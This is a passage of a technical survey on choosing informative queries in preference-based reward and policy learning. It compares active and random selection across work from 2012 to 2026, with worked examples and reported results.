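The experiments support the claim that active selection speeds up learning, but only on some tasks. All three methods eventually learned the target policy on all four tasks, so the experiments don't support calling active selection "essential", if that means the learner can't succeed without it.

When Wilson and colleagues examined the random queries on Mountain Car and Cart-Pole, they found that the two runs in a query were often hard to tell apart and that later queries tended to resemble earlier ones. They attributed both problems to the plateaus in the policy space, and concluded that random queries quickly become less informative.

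The second fault arises because random selection, the baseline, draws every query from the same distribution. Once the learner can predict the answers to typical pairs from the prior, more such pairs teach it little, and its remaining uncertainty is about situations that the prior seldom produces. The active methods draw their policies from the posterior, so the pairs change as the learner improves. Wilson and colleagues report that the selected queries were more diverse and had more effect on the posterior, but they give no measurements of either.

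Acrobot left little room for improvement, since no selection rule could save more than the 25 queries that random selection needed.

Active selection produced practically no gain on the bicycle task. This is the more surprising case because the bicycle has by far the largest query space of the four tasks, and it should have gained the most if the size of the space made random selection wasteful.

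Wilson and colleagues offer two reasons, the long runs and the choice of start states. When a 300-step run starts from one of the nearly balanced states that P̂₀ supplied, a bad rider soon looks different from a good one. They add that good balancing policies are not rare. If, say, one prior policy in a thousand rode well enough, identifying one would take about ten bits of information, which 20 reasonably informative answers could supply however many parameters the policy had. The selection rules therefore had little room to improve the results.

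### What the saving cost

The price of expected belief change is computation. Wilson and colleagues found it about ten times slower than query by disagreement. To score a candidate query, the learner has to predict the answer under every sampled policy, and each prediction means running that policy repeatedly from the candidate's start state. With 100 candidates, 200 sampled policies, 50 runs per policy and ten steps per run, choosing one query takes 10 million simulated steps. Query by disagreement only simulates two policies per start state, so checking 100 start states with the same number of runs takes 100,000 steps. (These settings are invented, since the 2012 paper doesn't give its own. The overall slowdown would be smaller than the hundredfold difference here, because both methods also have to sample the posterior.)

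A learner could run fewer simulations by generating several candidate pairs from each start state. A sampled policy's simulated runs depend on the start state and not on the pair, so the learner can reuse the same runs for every pair from that state. Ten start states with ten pairs each would need a tenth of the simulation of 100 start states with one pair each, although the candidates would be less varied.

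Selecting queries saves the expert less time if they have to wait for each one. At ten seconds per answer, 500 random queries take 83 minutes and 50 selected ones take about eight. But if the learner needed a minute to select each query, the expert would spend nearly an hour on the 50, most of it waiting. Query by disagreement might then be the better choice. The paper's text gives no query count for it on Mountain Car, but if expected belief change did only slightly better, query by disagreement must have achieved most of the same saving in queries with a tenth of the computing time.

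Unlike the random baseline, the active methods draw policies from the posterior instead of the prior and then filter the resulting queries, one with a threshold and the other with a score. The experiments change both things at once, so they don't show how much each contributed to the saving.

The threshold may have contributed little. If the car's pushes had been coded as ±0.001 with unscaled states, even the most different pair of ten-step runs would have got a right answer only about 68% of the time, which provides about 0.1 bits of information. Fifty such answers would provide five bits at most, probably too few to learn to rock the car. Wilson and colleagues therefore probably used larger units, and with pushes of ±1 almost any two random policies pass the threshold. Query by disagreement would then have been little more than asking about pairs drawn from the posterior. A third learner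 that always asked about the first pair it drew from the posterior, without any filter, would have settled this, but the 2012 experiments did not include one.

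## How do later methods search for informative pairs?

With expected belief change, the learner of Wilson and colleagues had to simulate every sampled policy from every candidate start state. Most later methods avoid this cost by learning a reward function instead of a policy. In the commonest version, the designer supplies a list of features Φ(ξ) for each trajectory, such as its length or how much of it crosses grass, and the learner looks for one weight per feature:

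R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

A hypothesis is now a set of weights w. To find which trajectory has the higher reward under w, the learner multiplies and adds a few numbers. In the earlier illustration, scoring 100 candidate queries took 10 million simulated steps. With 200 sampled reward functions, the learner simulates only the 200 trajectories in those queries, which takes 2,000 steps, and then computes 20,000 differences in reward.

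Learning a reward also changes which queries are useful. A policy learner must learn what the target policy does in particular states, so it gains most from start states that the target policy would visit. A reward learner estimates weights that apply in every state. If someone prefers a long paved route to a short one across grass, a delivery robot learns something about grass that applies on every street, even if neither route is what the person had in mind. To be informative, though, the two routes must trade one feature against another. Two routes of the same length over the same surfaces teach a reward learner nothing, although they could show a policy learner which way to turn.

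### Scoring a pair

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag scored a new behaviour by its *expected utility of selection*. Their expert compares each new behaviour with the best one so far, so the learner only has to search for one trajectory at a time. If the expert makes no errors, the score is

EUS(ξ) = E[ max( R(ξ), R(ξ_best) ) ]

where the average runs over the reward functions that are still plausible. It is the reward the learner expects from the winner of the comparison. The exact average is expensive, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it with two fitted scoring functions, one assuming that the new behaviour wins and one assuming that it loses. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent policies for Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment.

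Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a different score, *volume removal*. Each answer lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it poorly, and the learner picks the query that removes the most weight even if the less helpful answer comes back. Let p(w) be the probability that a person with weights w prefers the first trajectory, and p̄ its average over the posterior. The answer "first" removes 1 − p̄ of the total and the answer "second" removes p̄, so the score is

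min( p̄, 1 − p̄ )

This score depends only on the average prediction. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever that prediction gives each trajectory an even chance of winning, whatever the reason. Under the logistic response model, where the probability of an answer depends on the difference in reward, every hypothesis gives two identical trajectories an even chance, so a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score.

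*Information gain* avoids this problem by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true weights:

I = H₂(p̄) − E[ H₂(p(w)) ]

H₂ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits, the same function that measured the cost of expert errors above. The first term is how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second is how unsure each hypothesis is, averaged over the posterior. Here are both scores for four queries, with four equally plausible hypotheses:

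| Predictions of the four hypotheses | Average p̄ | Volume removal | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.41 bits |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

In the last row, every hypothesis gives the two answers equal probability. Both terms equal one bit and cancel, so the query scores zero, as it does under expected belief change. In the first row, the answer is just as hard for the learner to predict, so the first term is still one bit. But each hypothesis gives one answer a fairly high probability, so the second term is only 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits.

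In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) interpret the two terms as separate aims. Maximising the first speeds up learning, and minimising the second favours questions that the person can answer with confidence. This holds only to the extent that the response model correctly predicts what people find easy.

Information gain and expected utility of selection can favour different queries. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. One pair of trajectories shows two crashes, with rewards of −10 and −14 under the first function and −14 and −10 under the second. Another pair shows two decent runs, with rewards of 8 and 6 under the first and 6 and 8 under the second. Comparing the crashes gives 0.87 bits of information and comparing the decent runs gives 0.47, because the crashes differ more in reward, so the person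 is less likely to err. But the expected utility of selection is −10 for the crashes and 8 for the decent runs. Akrour and colleagues' rule therefore makes sense when a real robot has to perform every run, or when the person may stop at any time and keep the best behaviour so far. Information gain suits a learner that will optimise the finished reward function afterwards.

A linear reward is easy to score but can need many features. In the mini-golf task that Bıyık and colleagues gave a robot arm, eight targets have different values. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, whereas a nonlinear one needs only the speed and angle of the shot. They modelled the nonlinear reward with a Gaussian process, which represents a belief about a whole function without fixing its shape in advance. This makes information gain harder to estimate, because the learner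 has to sample the function repeatedly for every trajectory instead of sampling one set of weights for all of them. They addressed this with a formula that uses the estimated rewards of the two trajectories and the uncertainty about them. They report better data efficiency than several baselines in simulations and a user study, but the method is practical only with few features.

### Where the candidates come from

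Sadigh and colleagues searched for high-scoring pairs by treating the control inputs of both trajectories as continuous unknowns and adjusting them step by step to raise the score. This can produce comparisons that no recorded run contains, but it requires equations for the dynamics, and the score has many local peaks. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say in *CRED* that direct optimisation of information gain often stops at one of these peaks, so the person has to answer more questions.

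A fixed pool of trajectories removes the optimisation problem, because the learner computes each trajectory's features once and then only scores pairs. Even 1,000 trajectories make 499,500 pairs, but these may all be poor queries, because a robot that moves at random seldom produces a clear trade-off between two things a person cares about.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, took candidates from the robot's own planning. Their robot first learns a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To choose an action, it then plans inside this network:

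1. Sample a batch of action sequences and predict where each would lead.
2. Score the predicted trajectories with the current reward estimate, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states.
3. Keep the best ones, centre the next batch on them, and repeat.

The planner produces many imagined trajectories that the robot never carries out. At one randomly chosen moment per episode, Liu and colleagues save some of these from every round of planning, then show the person the pairs with the highest information gain. They include the early rounds because trajectories from the last round alone would be too similar to compare, since the planner has nearly settled on one plan by then.

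All the trajectories saved in an episode start from the state the robot was in at that moment. The pairs are therefore proper trajectory preference queries, and the robot doesn't need a simulator that can restart from any state. The person can also reject a dangerous plan before the robot tries it. Liu and colleagues report that their method needed far less interaction with the environment than methods without a dynamics model. This saves robot time, but doesn't by itself mean fewer questions. The learner has to collect data for the dynamics model first, but it can reuse the model for people with different preferences. If the model is inaccurate, the person may be judging motions that the robot cannot perform.

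### Choosing the environment as well

Tung and colleagues' CRED also generates candidates from the learner's current beliefs. It samples many sets of reward weights from the posterior, keeps a smaller number that point in very different directions, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then scores every pair of trajectories by information gain. This resembles query by disagreement, except that each hypothesis is a reward function, so the learner must solve a planning problem to find the behaviour it implies.

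CRED's second part changes the surroundings in which the trajectories take place. Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route is 100 metres and the alternative is 150 metres. If both are paved, nearly everyone will prefer the short one, so there is little point in asking. The learner can instead ask about an altered map where the short route is all grass. Someone who considers a metre of grass as bad as 1.3 metres of paving would still take the short route, because it is equivalent to 130 metres of paving. Someone who considers it as bad as 1.8 metres would take the detour, because the short route is now equivalent to 180. The person's choice therefore helps the learner estimate how much they dislike grass.

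CRED uses Bayesian optimisation to find such maps. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the environments it has tried, then tries another whose predicted score is either high or very uncertain. In each environment it repeats the search for the best pair.

A reward learner can use imagined environments because the reward weights it learns also apply in the real one. An answer about imagined grass, for example, also applies to real grass. A policy learner would gain less, since an answer about what to do on an altered map may not apply on the real map. The designer still has to decide what the learner may change. This was the wind strength in a lunar-landing task, the object positions in a tabletop task, and the road surfaces in the delivery task.

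Tung and colleagues simulated ten users per task, each with different true weights, and measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards. CRED reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the tabletop and 0.906 for navigation. It passed 0.95 within four queries for the lander and ten for the tabletop. One baseline also used information gain but chose from pre-generated random runs. The other generated its queries from the policy that was best under the learner's average belief, with some random exploration, and levelled off at around 0.6.

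Removing either CRED's environment search or its sampling of different rewards made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was also worse, except in navigation, where random runs in random environments were competitive with CRED. Tung and colleagues point out that these runs did not have to reach the goal, so their features varied more. None of the baselines picked queries at random from a shared pool of candidates, so the experiments compare ways of generating candidates but don't measure how much scoring them adds.

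In the user study, 25 people answered six queries per task under each of three methods. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as a robot that avoids carrying coffee over electronics, so that the reward to recover was known. The table gives medians.

| | CRED | Random runs in random environments | Average-belief policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
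| Correlation with the true reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload, lower is better | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages in accuracy were statistically significant, except for the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 on the tabletop. People found the random runs the hardest to compare, even in navigation, where random runs had worked well with simulated users. A simulated user can easily compare two routes that never reach the destination. CRED's main drawback is the computation it requires, because it must plan a new set of trajectories for every environment it considers.

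### A posterior over a neural reward function

Estimating information gain requires a varied sample of plausible reward functions. Sampling is easy when the reward function has five weights but hard when it is a neural network. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used small networks with two layers of 64 units. For a simulated walker with 17 state variables, such a network has about 5,400 parameters. A bell-curve posterior over all of them would need a table of about 29 million variances and covariances.

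Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets the network vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries. It finds these directions by training the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and recording how the parameters move. If θ* is the network at the end of this training and the columns of A are the 200 directions, every network the learner considers has the form

θ = A z + θ*

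where z is a list of 200 numbers. The learner keeps a bell-curve belief about z and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Here z plays the part of the object's position, and each answer is a measurement. The correction is proportional to the surprise. If the learner gave the first trajectory a 90% chance and the person chose it, the surprise is 0.1. If the person chose the second, the surprise is 0.9 and the correction is nine times as large, in the opposite direction.

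The filter only needs the latest answer, whereas the competing methods retrained on all previous answers. After each update, the learner samples 100 values of z, turns them into 100 reward networks, and uses their predictions to calculate information gain for pairs from a pool of 150,000. The form of information gain given above equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the network's parameters, but the learner only has to compute the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer.

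Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks with walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each query showed two 50-step clips, and each learner had 60 queries after the initial eight. The researchers simulated the answers from the task's true reward, with errors in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, while two alternatives took 355 and 780. It was also about five times as fast as an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and it predicted held-out answers at least as well as the others.

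Choosing the queries contributed little to this result. Zhou and Biyik compared each method with a version of itself that asked random queries, using a normalised measure of how well the learner predicted answers over the whole run:

| Method | Gain from selecting queries | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
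| Sampling of the last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With selected queries, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. By subtraction, PreferenceEKF with random queries would still have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected queries, so most of its advantage came from making better use of each answer.

The choice of score did matter. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with the uncertainty of the predicted answer, the first term of the formula alone, PreferenceEKF no longer did better with selected queries than with random ones. Scoring queries by disagreement between the sampled networks did no better. This fits the coin-toss example, since the first term is high even for a question that nobody could answer reliably.

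The same paper includes a test on crowdsourced human preferences. None of the five methods predicted these preferences well, and none did better with selected queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a single bell curve cannot represent. In the simulated tasks, policies trained on the different methods' reward functions performed about equally well, even though some methods made better predictions.

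### One fitted model and a penalty for similar pairs

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, fitted a cost function to the person's comparisons without using a posterior. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost function goes straight into a model predictive controller, which at every step finds the short plan with the lowest cost, carries out its first action, and then plans again. The result is therefore a working policy.

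They require both trajectories to start in the same state. If the aim is to bring a machine to rest at a certain point, a trajectory that starts there and never moves will beat even the best possible trajectory from anywhere else. The person's answer would reveal nothing about how good the second trajectory is compared with others from its own start state. This is a stronger reason for a shared start state than convenience, although many reward learners, including PreferenceEKF, pair clips without requiring one.

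With a single fitted model, the learner cannot average over hypotheses. It measures uncertainty by how close the predicted probability P is to one half:

U = 0.5 − |P − 0.5|

The coin-toss problem returns, because two nearly identical trajectories have nearly the same cost, so the choice between them always looks uncertain. El Hasnaouy and colleagues therefore multiply U by a measure of diversity. This measure adds the distance between the two trajectories to the distance between the candidate pair and the most similar pair the person has already judged.

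The sum discourages identical trajectories without ruling them out. A pair of identical trajectories at distance 4 from any earlier pair scores 0.5 × (4 + 0) = 2. A pair that is equally far from earlier ones, with trajectories 2 apart and a predicted probability of 0.7, scores 0.3 × (4 + 2) = 1.8, so the useless identical pair ranks higher. Information gain would reject the identical pair automatically, but it requires a posterior. In the paper's tests, the sum still gave better results than either distance alone.

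The test system was three masses joined by springs, with forces on the outer two. A simulated judge preferred whichever trajectory came to rest sooner and broke ties in favour of the smaller peak force. The learner began with 20 labelled pairs and chose 20 more from a pool of 280. On 200 new start states, its controller needed 8.5 time steps on average to bring the masses to rest, compared with 8.9 for a controller trained on all 300 pairs. The judge preferred the learner's controller in 101 of the 200 cases, so 40 labels did about as well as 300. The learner's controller also did better than one trained on 20 initial pairs and 20 chosen at random.

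A second version generated new pairs during learning. It picked a start state far from the earlier ones and compared the current controller with a randomly chosen older one. In 98 of 200 cases, the judge preferred this version's final controller to the one trained on 300 pairs.

The count of 40 labels is somewhat too low. After each answer, the learner fitted the cost function twice from different starting values and kept the version whose controller brought the masses to rest sooner in trial runs. It needed the judge's true criterion to make this choice. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a person would have to compare the two controllers, which adds at least one more question per round. The judge also never made a mistake, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method handles noisy answers.

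### Asking about what the teacher neglected

Information gain relies on the posterior to show where the learner is uncertain, so the method won't select a pair if the learner is confident about the answer but wrong. For example, if every sampled reward function gives the first trajectory a 95% chance of winning, the information gain is zero, even if the person would choose the second.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a common cause of such errors. A teacher first demonstrates a task, such as carrying coffee across a table, and keeps the cup well away from a laptop but ignores how close it comes to someone sitting nearby. The demonstrations then mislead the robot about how much distance from the person matters. An earlier method by the same group detects which features the teacher neglected, and a language model identifies features irrelevant to the task,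 such as the distance to an apple.

Merker and colleagues use this information to rewrite the learner's beliefs before the first query. They start from a bell-curve summary of what the demonstrations taught and treat each group of features differently:

- For features that the teacher handled well, they keep the estimated weights and the uncertainty about them.
- For neglected features, they discard the estimates and make all weights equally plausible.
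- For irrelevant features, they set the expected weight to zero, with more confidence when the language model is more certain.

The method selects pairs by ordinary information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is now in the neglected features, so the method picks pairs that differ in those features.

The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that feature. To interpret the answer, the learner gives each feature an attention weight β in the response model:

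P(first preferred) = exp(Σ β_l w_l Φ_l(ξ₁)) / [ exp(Σ β_l w_l Φ_l(ξ₁)) + exp(Σ β_l w_l Φ_l(ξ₂)) ]

The sums run over the features l. Setting β to zero for the laptop amounts to assuming that the person ignored it, so the answer does not change the learner's belief about the laptop. A pair that differs only in distance to the laptop then has no information gain. The attention weights therefore affect both how the learner interprets an answer and which question it asks.

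The simulations used a robot arm in two scenes, with one or two neglected features, for 20 combinations in total. The main baseline also used information gain but kept the original beliefs from the demonstrations. Compared with this baseline, rewriting the beliefs improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the trajectories that the learner ranked highest. The largest gap, 30.8%, appeared after four queries in one of the combinations. Another baseline kept the original beliefs but scored queries only by what they would reveal about the neglected features. It also learned more slowly than the method with rewritten beliefs, so asking about the right features wasn't enough while the misleading estimates remained.

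Twelve people then answered ten queries per task in a study of the coffee task, under four conditions, with or without the rewritten beliefs and with or without the explanation. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

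The study favoured the method in two ways. A simulated teacher provided the demonstrations and ignored one feature completely, and the robot received the correct list of neglected features instead of having to detect them. In the simulations, where detection could fail, the robot sometimes discarded a good estimate and so started out worse.

Explanations can also do harm if they continue for too long. When one feature had been neglected, the simulated learner improved quickly and then got worse. The answers showed that distance to the person mattered, but not how much compared with the laptop. As the learner raised the weight for the person, the limit on the total size of the weights pushed the others down, and no answer corrected this. Some participants noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. Merker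 and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the learner resolves its uncertainty, but have not tested when or how quickly to do so.

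## When does active selection beat random selection?

A designer can choose where trajectory preference queries (TPQs) come from once, before the first answer arrives. The 2012 random baseline worked this way and still learned all four tasks. Wilson and colleagues called active selection "essential", but this is true only in the weak sense that someone has to choose the source of the queries.

A learner that uses earlier answers to choose each new query can need far fewer answers, depending on the problem. In the 2012 experiments, active selection saved more than 90% of queries on Mountain Car compared with random selection, but almost none on the bicycle task.

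### Ranking objects by distance to an unknown point

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a problem very similar to the one in the 2012 response model. The objects have known positions in a d-dimensional space. Only the person being asked knows where the ideal point is, and they prefer whichever of two objects is nearer to it. The learner asks for comparisons until it can rank all n objects by their distance from the ideal point. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test, in which a doctor finds a good prescription among millions by repeatedly asking "better or worse?"

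For TPQs from a single start state, the ideal point corresponds to the trajectory that a deterministic target policy would produce from that state, and the objects correspond to the trajectories shown. The match is imperfect because each start state has its own ideal point.

In two dimensions, the points equally far from two objects form a straight line, and the answer shows which side of it the ideal point is on. After several answers, the ideal point must lie in a region bounded by such lines. If the line for a new pair misses this region, the learner can work out the answer without asking. Otherwise, the answer removes part of the region, ideally half.

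Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the objects in random order, compares each with those already ranked, and skips any comparison whose answer it can work out, rather than searching for the best cut. Once k objects are ranked, the chance that a comparison with a new object cuts the region, and so has to be asked, is at most proportional to 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the algorithm asks at most C/k of them on average, where C is proportional to the dimension d. Summing over all n objects gives an average of at most a constant times d log n questions. This is close to the minimum, because about n^(2d) rankings are possible and distinguishing them takes about 2d log₂ n one-bit answers.

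A learner that draws pairs at random mostly asks about lines that miss the region. To be certain of the ranking, it needs every line that borders the final region, and there are at least d of these. If it draws m of the N = n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, the chance of including d particular ones is about (m/N)^d. With 100 objects there are 4,950 pairs, and the formulas give:

| Dimensions | Minimum number of answers | Random comparisons for an even chance of certainty |
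| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24 | at least 3,500 |
| 10 | about 100 | at least 4,600 |

In simulations with 100 objects, the adaptive algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum.

These results assume that the learner knows every object's position, that every answer is correct, and that no ranking is much more likely than the others. The learner must also find the exact ranking, and adaptive selection helps more with that than with a control task.

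### How much precision the task needs

A simpler problem shows why precision matters. Suppose the target is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner can pick a point and ask whether the target is above or below it. An adaptive learner halves the remaining interval with each question. A learner that picks m points at random is left with an interval of average width 2/(m + 2).

| Width of the remaining interval | Questions when halving | Questions at random |
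| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 198 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,998 |

Active selection's advantage over random selection grows from less than fivefold to about two-hundredfold as the required precision increases. Learning a policy often requires little precision, which may be why 25 random queries were enough on Acrobot.

Another of Jamieson and Nowak's results supports the same point for rankings. If a learner correctly ranks m randomly chosen objects, the fraction of pairs misordered by any full ranking consistent with that ranking is, on average, at most proportional to d/m². A learner could choose the m objects in advance and ask about all of their roughly m²/2 pairs. Halving this bound would take twice as many questions, however many objects there were in total. An adaptive learner would need fewer questions, but the fixed plan is workable.

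### When no question splits the candidates well

Choosing each query based on earlier answers saves little if every available query separates only a few candidates from the rest. Suppose there are 100 candidate policies and each query can only confirm or rule out one of them. The learner needs about 50 queries on average to find the target, whether it chooses them one at a time or follows a list written beforehand.

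Jamieson and Nowak found a geometric version of this problem. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of n objects produce a region with n − 1 sides. If the ideal point lies in that region, a learner may have to ask about every side, which takes 99 questions for 100 objects rather than 24. They considered such arrangements atypical and analysed the average case instead.

When comparisons are noisy, active selection may also save few of them. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies how to find the best k of n items. With random selection, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to n log n / Δ², where Δ is the gap in win rate between the kth and (k+1)th best items. The two items that are hardest to separate therefore determine how many comparisons every item gets. An active learner can stop comparing an item once it is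 clear whether that item belongs in the top k.

Suppose two of 100 policies lie 0.01 from the dividing line and the other 98 lie 0.1 from it. By the inverse-square rule, each distant policy needs a hundredth as many comparisons as a close one. The active learner then needs about 3% as many comparisons in total as the random learner. If all 100 policies were 0.01 from the line, active selection would save almost no comparisons.

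### What errors change

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability p, Jamieson and Nowak's learner can repeat each question and take a majority vote. This multiplies the number of questions by 1/(1 − 2p)² and a logarithmic factor. The first factor is about 1.6 when one answer in ten is wrong and about 6 when three in ten are. Adaptive selection therefore keeps most of its advantage if the error rate is the same for every question.

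In the 2012 response model, though, the expert errs most on close comparisons. As the learner narrows down the target, the remaining candidates behave more alike, so the questions that could separate them become harder to answer. If the distances to the target differ by only 0.1 when σ = 1, the expert is right 54% of the time, and the factor rises to about 157.

In the number-line problem, suppose the person compares the target with the chosen point under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Once the remaining uncertainty is smaller than σ, halving no longer works. The typical error then shrinks like 1/√m for both learners, so adaptivity reduces the number of questions needed by only a constant factor. A standard large-sample calculation puts this factor at about 3.5 for σ = 0.1 and 35 for σ = 0.01. It grows as σ shrinks because most of the useful questions lie within a few σ of the target,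 where the adaptive learner can ask all its questions and the random learner asks few.

Repeating a question also fails if the same person makes the same mistake each time. Jamieson and Nowak instead used other objects as indirect evidence. If object B lies between A and C in the ranking, comparing A with B and B with C helps to rank A against C. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, placing the sounds in two or three dimensions. In two dimensions, the algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons, and its answers disagreed with 31% of the human judgements. The fitted positions disagreed with 23%, so much of the error came from treating similarity as distance. The test had no random baseline, so it shows that adaptive selection can work on human data but not how many fewer questions it needs than random selection.

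### Ensemble disagreement and its first ablation

In theory, the learner should ask about pairs for which the remaining hypotheses predict different answers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied a version of this idea that takes little compute to neural reward functions. They trained three networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons collected so far. For each query they needed, they drew ten candidate pairs of clips and used each network to predict the preferred clip. They then showed people the pairs with the highest variance across the networks' predictions.

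Predictions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.14, while three predictions of 0.5 have a variance of zero. The rule therefore avoids pairs for which every network predicts a probability of 0.5. But three networks are a small sample. If a fifth of the plausible reward functions give the second clip a higher reward than the first, three functions drawn independently will all rank the clips the same way 52% of the time, and the learner may not detect the disagreement.

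People answered 700 queries for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. With 700 answers, the robots performed almost as well as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. To test whether selecting queries by disagreement had helped, Christiano and colleagues chose queries at random instead, using simulated answers. They concluded that selection by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and called the rule "a crude approximation". The evidence on Atari is weak because each curve averages only about three runs.

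Another ablation, in which the learner collected all its comparisons at the start of training, was more damaging. The learner learned only part of the reward and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

These two ablations help separate the effect of updating the source of the queries from the effect of scoring the candidates, which the 2012 experiments had mixed. The random learner of 2017 drew clips from the policy's behaviour throughout training. That policy depended on earlier answers, so the source of the queries was adaptive even though the choice among them was random. Collecting comparisons only at the start is closer to the 2012 baseline, which always drew its policies from the prior. The 2017 results therefore suggest that keeping the source of queries up to date matters more than scoring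 the candidates.

### Informative questions about the wrong places

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found more support for scoring in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers that can make mistakes, skip queries, declare ties or give more weight to the end of a clip. On a four-legged walking task, they compared several selection rules over ten runs each. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement, or by the uncertainty of a single network, worked better than random selection. Choosing queries to cover the range of available clips was no better than random and took longer.

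Selection by uncertainty also produced more ties, yet the robot performed better. A tie is useful to a reward learner because it shows that two clips have similar total reward. The 2012 expert couldn't declare a tie and would have had to guess, so this advantage may not apply to TPQs. Lee and colleagues compared the rules on only one task and warned that the effects of design choices vary between tasks.

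*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests why elaborate selection rules often do only slightly better than random. In its simplest experiment, an agent moves through a 10 × 10 square towards a goal. The clips on which the reward networks disagreed most were mostly from places that the agent's current policy did not visit. Networks trained on few answers can easily disagree about such places. An answer about a far corner can make the reward function more accurate there without helping the agent improve its current route.

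The agent learned faster when the queries came from its recent behaviour. The reward function learned this way may differ from the true one, but it gave the agent better guidance towards the goal. As in the 2017 ablations, the gain came from updating the source of the queries. A learner can still use disagreement to select among clips of recent behaviour.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active with random selection under equal budgets, using language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote several replies to a prompt, another model judged pairs of them, and the first model trained directly on the judgements. Compared with random selection, active selection did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model's replies, and it made each round of querying and training take about 20 times as long.

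Active selection helped prevent some failures. With the smallest Gemma model and one of the judges, random selection reduced accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection hardly changed accuracy. The benefit was much smaller for the other models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which was quite different from those discussed so far. It first picked the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. Selecting by information gain would tend to avoid such pairs, because a large difference means that the model already predicts one answer confidently. The experiment is good evidence against the rule they tested but weak evidence against selection by disagreement. The random baseline also drew pairs from the current model's replies, so the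 source of queries was again adaptive.

How well a selection rule works can also depend on how many answers have been collected. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares selection rules on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, in batches of 50 and over 50 runs. D-optimal design, a classical method that spreads questions across the possible directions of the parameters, did well early but improved little later. Uncertainty sampling, which adapts to the answers, started slowly and eventually caught up with the best method, probably because the first few answers give an adaptive learner little information. A rule that combines both criteria gave the best results.

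Comparing active selection with random selection requires many random runs. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the performance of random sampling has varied by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings. A single lucky or unlucky run could therefore create an apparent gain or hide a real one. The paper also lists three situations in which active learning may do no better than random selection: when the learner starts with few labels, when it selects large batches at once, and when the data change between training and use.

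### What makes selection worthwhile

Active selection helps most when informative pairs are rare. If one random query in ten is informative, a learner that could recognise the informative ones would need up to 90% fewer answers. Even a perfect selection rule could save little when nearly every query is informative, as seems to have been the case in the bicycle task.

Plateaus in the policy space can make informative pairs this rare. Suppose 95% of policies drawn from the prior behave almost identically. Both policies in a random pair then come from this group about 90% of the time, and avoiding those pairs could alone account for a tenfold saving like the one on Mountain Car.

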